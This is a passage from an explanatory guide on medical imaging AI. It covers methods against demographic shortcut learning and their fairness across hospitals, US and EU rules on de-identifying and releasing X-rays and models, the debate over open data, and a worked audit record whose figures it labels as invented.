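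They recommend reducing encoding of the attribute to the lowest level that keeps predictions accurate. When disease rates differ between groups, adversarial removal is therefore worth trying with a small λ or within each diagnosis. Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023) point out in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* that a network may have to use the attribute to remove its traces. For example, it might have to recognise an older chest to make its features resemble those of a younger one.

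### Separating disease from the attribute

*Disentanglement* splits the internal features into two parts, z₁ for the disease and z₂ for the attribute. Each part learns to predict its own label, and a penalty *D* discourages them from sharing information:

L = ½(L_disease + L_attribute) + λ D(z₁, z₂)

The diagnosis uses only z₁.

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) compared three versions of *D* with rebalancing and adversarial removal. The first version is distance correlation, which is zero only if the two parts are independent. The second, MINE, trains an extra network to estimate their mutual information. The third, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), measures how much their distributions differ.

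The researchers used handwritten digits, CheXpert X-rays with sex as the shortcut for fluid around the lungs, and eye scans with an artificial filter as the shortcut for drusen (deposits under the retina). The shortcut matched the correct label in 95% of the training images. In the hardest test, it matched the wrong label 95% of the time.

| Method | AUC for fluid, link reversed | AUC for drusen, link reversed | Sex predicted from z₁ (50% is guessing) | Training time on X-rays |
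|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.46 | 0.74 | 85% | 6 min |
| Rebalancing | 0.84 | 0.90 | 67% | 2 min |
| Adversarial | 0.64 | 0.93 | 69%* | 19 min |
| Adversarial, rebalanced | 0.72 | 0.92 | 61%* | 8 min |
| Distance correlation | 0.49 | 0.88 | 76% | 14 min |
| Distance correlation, rebalanced | 0.85 | 0.98 | 54% | 3 min |
| MINE | 0.85 | 0.97 | 52% | 52 min |
| MMD | 0.49 | 0.82 | 82% | 5 min |

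*The adversarial method does not split the features, so this figure is for all of them.

Müller and Berens favour distance correlation with rebalancing, which did about as well as MINE in far less time. They conclude that the best combinations work better than rebalancing alone. The eye scan results support this, but on the X-rays the AUC was 0.85, compared with 0.84 for rebalancing alone, and results varied much more than that between training runs. Disentanglement did reduce how well z₁ encoded sex. The network trained with rebalancing alone encoded sex more strongly but diagnosed almost as well when the link was reversed, so this is another model that encoded an attribute without relying on it much.

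MMD performed poorly, which the researchers think may be due to its sensitivity to how the features are distributed. A simpler explanation is that the MMD penalty, as used here, doesn't stop z₁ and z₂ from sharing information. It can be zero even if z₂ is an exact copy of z₁, because their distributions are then identical.

The methods generally helped less when the shortcut was weaker. The networks had only four features at the last stage, which is unusually few, and the developer knew the one shortcut in advance. A network used in practice might rely on another shortcut once the first is gone. Disentanglement is most worth trying when a known shortcut is strong and rebalancing alone has not removed enough of it.

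*Representation Disentanglement for Fair Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (Sun, Li and Sun, 2026) tested a newer method on 34,809 CheXpert images. The method reduced demographic structure in the features by 59%, with a slight loss in AUC. The 59% reduction describes what the features encode, so it doesn't show how much fairer the diagnoses became.

### Fair at one hospital, unfair at another

Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) prove in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* that methods for removing attributes have fundamental limits when the test data come from the same distribution as the training data. These methods would be easier to justify for a model that has to work in a different hospital, where the link between attribute and disease may have changed.

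Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, tested this on six chest X-ray datasets. They trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR, varying the diagnosis, the attribute, the training method and its settings, and used the other five datasets to represent new hospitals.

When tested on data from the same source as their training data, models that encoded an attribute more strongly tended to have larger differences in missed disease between groups. The correlation was 0.82 for age when models identified X-rays with no abnormal finding, and 0.59 for sex when they identified pneumothorax. Yang and colleagues conclude that the models use demographic shortcuts. These correlations are weaker evidence than changing the attribute in an image, because a training setting could increase both encoding and unfairness without one causing the other.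 But the same pattern across several diseases and attributes makes shortcuts a plausible explanation.

Corrections worked well when models were tested on data from the same source as their training data. With ordinary training, the share of enlarged hearts that the model missed differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 or over. Adversarial removal and Group DRO, a training method that concentrates on the group with the largest error, both closed this gap with a similar AUC. However, among models that identified normal X-rays, those with more equal error rates between groups tended to have less equal calibration.

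The researchers also studied eye and skin images, and their preprint, *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), gives more detail. In 6,800 eye images, the share of retinal disease that models missed differed by 43 percentage points between age groups but only 3 between the sexes. Corrections reduced these differences with little loss of AUC. In 32,259 skin images, the differences were below 2 percentage points even with ordinary training, so there was little to correct.

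Models with a high AUC on data from the source they were trained on usually had a high AUC on data from other sources, but fairness carried over less reliably. In 5 of the 16 combinations of diagnosis and attribute, models that were fairer on the original source tended to be less fair on the others. In another 3, fairness on the original source only weakly predicted fairness on the others.

For example, a model trained on CheXpert wrongly classified almost the same share of sick men and women as healthy at Stanford. On MIMIC-CXR, that share rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points.

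### Choosing a model for an unseen hospital

Yang and colleagues then tested rules for choosing a model using only data from the setting where it was trained. They applied each rule to the models whose AUC was close to the best ordinary model's and measured how fair the chosen model was in other settings. On average, choosing the model that encoded the attribute least gave fairer results than choosing the one with the smallest fairness gap in the training setting. Among the training methods, adversarial removal of the attribute did best.

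This is useful evidence, but the published p-values, some below 10⁻⁹⁰, make it look stronger than it is. The comparison covered 42 combinations of dataset, diagnosis and attribute, too few for the test used to produce p-values that small. The researchers apparently compared 1,000 random resamples of those 42 results, and more resamples would have made the p-values even smaller. Trafton's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* describes models trained with adversarial removal as only "slightly" fairer on new patients than those trained to do well on the worst-served group. At most 8 of the 42 combinations involved race, because CheXpert was the only outside dataset that recorded it.

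The adversarial method that removed the attribute overall performed best, ahead of a version that removed it within each diagnosis. Parikh and colleagues see no reason to prefer overall removal, and they show that even exact overall removal stops equalising the share of patients flagged in each group when disease rates change. Both results can hold if adversarial training removed only part of the attribute. The model would then have relied less on the attribute's link to disease, which differed at the new hospital, while still using real signs of disease.

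Suppose a developer has two equally accurate models and no data from the hospital that will use them. On the developer's own data, Model A has a 1-point gap between the sexes in missed disease, and a probe can predict sex from its features with an AUC of 0.90. Model B has a 3-point gap, and the probe's AUC is 0.65. The results from Yang's team slightly favour B. If the attribute were age and the disease became more common with age, the choice would be harder, because B might have lost information needed to predict the disease. Yang and colleagues advise matching a model's reliance on an attribute to the attribute's real effect on the disease, which requires knowing that effect.

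Choosing a newer, more general model doesn't solve the problem. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* found that a leading model showed larger differences between demographic groups than radiologists did.

A developer with data from several hospitals can simulate moving a model to a new hospital by training on all but one and checking which selection rule picks the fairer model for the one left out. The result may not hold where the model is eventually used, since that hospital may differ from all of them. Haoran Zhang, one of the lead researchers in Yang's team, told Trafton that hospitals should test outside models on their own patients and train their own when they have enough data. *The Case for Local AI Development* similarly argues for local development of models that detect tuberculosis and silicosis in former miners in southern Africa,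 because imported systems can lose accuracy on new populations, often more for some groups than others.

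## Deciding whether to release data or a model

The hospital has now cleaned Ms Carter's X-ray and report and tested them, along with the model it trained on them. Some risk remains whatever the results, so someone has to decide whether it is low enough to release the data or the model.

### A "very small" risk under US law

Under Expert Determination, an expert has to judge whether the risk of identification is "very small". HHS describes a cycle in which the expert estimates how easily the expected recipient could identify someone, changes the data in ways the hospital accepts, and estimates the risk again. The expert needs no particular degree, but the Office for Civil Rights (the HHS office that enforces the rule) can ask to see the written analysis.

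When facts are missing, the expert assumes the worst case. In one HHS example, a file contains a single 25-year-old man from a certain region. Five such men actually live there, so a guess at his name would be right one time in five. The expert has no source for that number and therefore treats the man as unique and recommends deleting his record. The expert also looks for the record that is easiest to identify, because the average risk across all records would hide it.

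The risk of re-identifying a patient depends on who receives the file as well as what it contains. A university group with no patient records of its own has nothing to match against Ms Carter's X-ray. A company that stores images for dozens of hospitals may hold another X-ray with her name on it, and matching software could link the two. An expert could reasonably approve release to the university group but not to the company.

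Earlier releases also affect the risk that a new release will identify patients. HHS allows an expert to approve two versions of the same data, for example one with precise locations and five-year age bands and another with broad locations and exact ages, provided that nobody can combine them to identify a patient. This is hard to guarantee with X-rays, because an image that appears in both versions is enough to match a patient's two records.

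Some experts put an expiry date on their approval because computing power and the availability of other data change. Data already shared do not automatically lose their status on that date, but an expert should reassess any further release. The usefulness of the data does not affect whether the risk is very small.

### Who could identify the patient under European law

In *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered coded comments that an EU agency had sent to Deloitte. Under the judgment, coded data can be anonymous for a recipient if the recipient can neither undo the coding while it controls the data nor identify people in other ways, such as by cross-checking with other information. The risk of identification is low enough if the law prohibits identification or if it is impossible in practice, for instance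 because it would take disproportionate time, money and labour.

Whether data count as personal can change when they are passed on. Suppose a research institute cannot identify Ms Carter but sends her file to a company that may be able to. The Court held that the data are then personal for that transfer and for anything the company does with them. A hospital that relies on the institute's inability to identify patients therefore has to control who receives the file from the institute.

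An open release has to protect patients against much more capable recipients. The EDPB cites an earlier case about a press release for journalists, in which the Court had to consider what investigative journalists could find out, not just what an ordinary reader could. By the same reasoning, a hospital that publishes X-rays has to consider people who have matching software and named X-rays to search with.

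Under the EDPB's draft guidelines, data are anonymous if nobody can isolate one person's record, link it to other data, or infer information about the person. Data that fail one of these three criteria need closer analysis but are not automatically rejected. The hospital can assess the criteria separately for each recipient, based on what that recipient is able to do (the contextual approach), or ignore differences between recipients (the simplified approach). Chest X-rays would probably fail the linkage criterion under the simplified approach. Under the contextual approach, they might still be anonymous for an institute that has no named X-rays and no way to get them.

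Consultation on the EDPB's draft anonymisation guidelines ran until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). In February, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor had responded with "marked unease" to the European Commission's separate proposal to redefine personal data, the National Law Review reports.

### When a trained model counts as anonymous

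A model's parameters can retain information about the patients whose data trained it. In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB (2024) concludes that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous and that authorities should judge each case. For a model to count as anonymous, there must be only an insignificant chance that someone using reasonable means could extract a training patient's data from it or obtain that data through queries, even by accident.

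A claim of anonymity has to hold for every patient, so a low average risk does not support it if an attack still exposes a few people.

The tests a model needs depend on who can use it. If a hospital publishes its model, it cannot know how many people will attack it or what methods they will use, while a model that only employees can reach faces a narrower range of attacks. Passing a test is evidence only that the model resists the attacks the test covered. The EDPB therefore also looks at how the developer selected the data, whether training included protections such as differential privacy, and what records the developer kept. If an authority cannot confirm from those records that the measures worked, it can find that the hospital failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

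The Opinion relies on 2014 criteria for anonymous data, which the new guidelines are meant to update. A hospital preparing a release now should read the Opinion and the guidelines together.

### The dispute over sharing

Jiang and colleagues, who ran the attack on redacted notes at NYU, argue that removing eighteen categories of identifier cannot give patients the anonymity they expect, but they offer no immediate replacement. They accept that statistics alone cannot settle how much risk is tolerable, but consider even a low chance of exposure serious for patients with rare histories or marginalised identities, especially when patients do not know that a model could identify them. In Straight Arrow News' *HIPAA promised to keep your medical data secret*, Lavender Jiang calls for "urgent updates" to the law to protect patients against the sale of such data.

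Simkó proposes governing scans as biometric data, like fingerprints. The success of X-ray matching is a better argument for this than the MirrorNet experiment, which paired each scan with a stranger's photograph and so does not support it. In the US, hospitals could no longer de-identify scans under Safe Harbor, which requires removing biometric identifiers, because the scan itself would be one. They would have to use Expert Determination instead. Less would change in Europe, where identifiable scans already fall under the stricter rules for health data.

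Seastedt, Schwab and colleagues (2022), in *Global healthcare fairness*, defend open datasets. They argue that the risk of re-identification will never be zero and that society should agree on an acceptable level. They say restrictions would slow research and would most harm patients in poorer countries, whom medical studies already neglect. They searched five years of US news and found 186 stories on re-identification. Of these, 23 discussed actual cases, none of which involved health data. Their review of the medical literature also found few reports of anyone publicly identifying a person from open health data.

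The news search is useful evidence that such attacks were not common knowledge, but, like the lack of known cases from MIMIC-III, it is weaker evidence that they did not happen. The search ended in September 2021, before AI agents could search the web for a person described in a text. Some of the team work at the Boston hospital whose records make up MIMIC.

Much of the disagreement arises because researchers have different attackers in mind. Seastedt and colleagues mainly consider criminals who want money, and who would do better to steal records with names and Social Security numbers. Hacking was the most common cause in the US breach reports they analysed, at 72%. Jiang and colleagues consider someone who has a complete list of patients and a trained model. Neither scenario covers a former partner who knows when Ms Carter was in hospital and wants to read the rest of her record.

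The two sides also don't share a common measure of risk. Jiang and colleagues object to calling a 0.34% risk safe, but that figure depends on the length of the attacker's list. Seastedt and colleagues want a threshold but don't propose one. A hospital can make progress by specifying who will receive the data or model and which attack it is concerned about before it chooses a limit.

Deciding who should bear the harm is harder, because a leak hurts the patients in the dataset, while a restriction hurts future patients who can't yet be identified. Seastedt and colleagues cite a breast cancer model that reflected patients' ethnicity rather than tumour biology, partly because hospitals stained tissue differently and one had more Black patients. Data from more places could weaken that kind of shortcut, but publishing more scans from the same few US hospitals would not. Under-represented patients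 may also face more of the privacy risk, as Medicaid patients did when Knolle and colleagues tested membership inference on emergency department data.

### Forms of access

Seastedt and colleagues also cite a survey in which most patients were comfortable sharing their data with their own hospital but not with companies. A hospital has options between publishing everything and sharing nothing.

| Form of access | Leak it stops | Leak it leaves |
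|---|---|---|
| Open release | None beyond what cleaning removed | Anyone with a named X-ray can search for a match |
| Release under an agreement | Misuse by people who keep to the terms | A user can break the terms or lose the file |
| Secure environment | Downloading the data or matching it with outside lists | A user may recognise a patient, and exported results or models may reveal one |
| Model only | Looking at the images or searching them directly | Membership inference and extraction of training data |

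Mistakes in an open release are close to permanent, because the hospital cannot recall copies. Seastedt and colleagues mention that Google cancelled a public release of chest X-rays after discovering patient details still in some of the images. If users must sign an agreement, the hospital at least knows who has the data. The MIMIC agreement also requires users to share their code, which helps other researchers check their work but cannot stop anyone from searching for a patient.

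A secure environment protects patients only if its operators check what researchers upload and export. A researcher who can upload a named X-ray can run the same search as an outsider, and one who can export a trained model may take some of the patients' information with it. Publishing a model's parameters lets an attacker run it without limit, whereas an online service can cap the number of queries and return only a yes or no, which makes membership inference harder.

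Releasing artificial images is another option. Festag (2026), in *Ensuring data protection for eye images by combining fine-tuned image synthesis*, describes a generator based on real eye photographs, with a filter that rejects any image too close to a real person's. In an evaluation with 2,000 photographs of 704 people, the filter caught over 97% of privacy threats. But the images it let through were less realistic than those it rejected, scoring 82.6 against 51.3 on a scale where lower is better. They could be useful for teaching, but a developer who trained a diagnostic model on them would need to test it on real photographs.

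Every form of access leaves shortcuts such as chest drains in place.

### The Weill Cornell incident

Weill Cornell Medicine in New York announced on 5 November 2026 that unnamed people had entered patients' information into AI tools for radiology research. It had learned of this on 6 September, according to *Patient info improperly used in radiology AI research, academic institution says* (Stempniak, 2026). The data came from NewYork-Presbyterian Hospital and an affiliated imaging service. They included medical record numbers, radiology examination numbers, dates and times of service, names of facilities and healthcare providers, diagnoses and treatment plans, but not patients' names, addresses or Social Security numbers.

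The data contained no names but were still not de-identified, because record numbers, examination numbers and exact dates are all on the Safe Harbor list. Someone with access to the hospital's index could have used the numbers to identify the patients. Weill Cornell said it had no evidence that anyone had misused the information or accessed it without authorisation. It suspended the research, asked for the data to be deleted and gave staff more training.

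Staff mishandled patient information by entering it without patients' permission and against the institution's privacy policies. The safeguard that failed was the institution's control over where staff could send data. Nothing in the account suggests that a model relied on an identifier or a protected attribute to make a diagnosis.

*Johns Hopkins alerts 3,182 patients after worker uploads data to unapproved AI* (Diaz, 2026) describes a similar case that had come to light a few weeks earlier, in which a worker put patient data into a tool that the institution had not approved. An audit of a planned release cannot catch such cases, because the data leave before anyone asks for approval. Blocking unapproved tools on machines that hold patient data would help, as would giving researchers an approved tool that does the same job.

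### An audit record for a chest X-ray release

Suppose a hospital wants to publish 30,000 chest X-rays from 12,000 patients and a model that detects pneumothorax. Before testing anything, it writes down who would receive the data and model, which attacks it expects and what results it would accept. All figures in this example are invented, and no law sets the limits on acceptable results. Ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

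| Question and test | Result | Limit set beforehand | Decision | Repeat if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Is an identifier still present?** Two people read every image from 3,000 random patients | None found; up to 10 of the 12,000 patients could be affected | 12 patients for controlled access; every image read for open release | Controlled access only | A new machine or text layout appears |
| **Can race be inferred?** A network predicts it for 2,000 held-out patients | AUC 0.94 (0.92 to 0.96) | If the interval is above 0.5, both tests of the diagnosis below are compulsory | Run both tests | The scanners or mix of patients change |
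| **Does the diagnosis depend on the drain?** Staff paint out drains in 400 X-rays and make control edits elsewhere | Score falls by 0.19 more than after the control (0.16 to 0.22) | 0.05 | Hold the model back | The hospital retrains the model |
| **Does the model miss more disease in Black patients?** It reads X-rays of 200 Black and 200 White patients with pneumothorax of similar severity, age and X-ray view | 2 points more missed (6 fewer to 10 more) | 5 points | Inconclusive; find more cases | More cases arrive or the model changes |
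| **Can a patient be traced?** A tester searches with named X-rays of 500 patients in the file and 500 who are not | Finds 94% of those in the file (92% to 96%); wrongly matches 12% of the others (9% to 15%) | 1% found, if users can bring in named X-rays | No open release | Matching software improves or the recipients change |
| **Does the model reveal who was in its training data?** An attack with 200 comparison models tests each patient | 38 patients with an AUC of at least 0.95 (margin up to 0.03 each) | No such patients | Hold the model back | The model changes or a new attack appears |

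The hospital puts the X-rays in a secure environment and does not release the model. Before the hospital admits researchers, a tester confirms that the system blocks an attempt to upload a named X-ray. The hospital also labels each image with its view and whether it shows a drain, so that researchers can check their own models for these shortcuts. The record gives the data version and who ran each test and when. It expires after two years even if none of the listed triggers has occurred.

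The first check for identifiers had failed. Readers found surnames printed sideways on X-rays from one machine, so the hospital corrected its program, cleaned every image again and drew a new sample. Rereading the old sample would mainly have confirmed that the known error was gone. The limit of 10 patients comes from the size of the new one. If *K* patients still had an identifier somewhere in their images, the chance that a random quarter of all patients would include none of them is about:

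0.75ᴷ

This is 5.6% for 10 patients and 4.2% for 11, so the hospital can rule out 11 or more with 95% confidence, assuming the readers noticed every identifier they saw.

The test has not shown that the gap between Black and White patients is acceptable. The difference of 2 points is below the limit of 5, but the interval extends to 10. If the model found 80% of cases in one group and 82% in the other, the hospital would need about 1,300 patients with pneumothorax in each group to bring the top of the interval down to 5 points.
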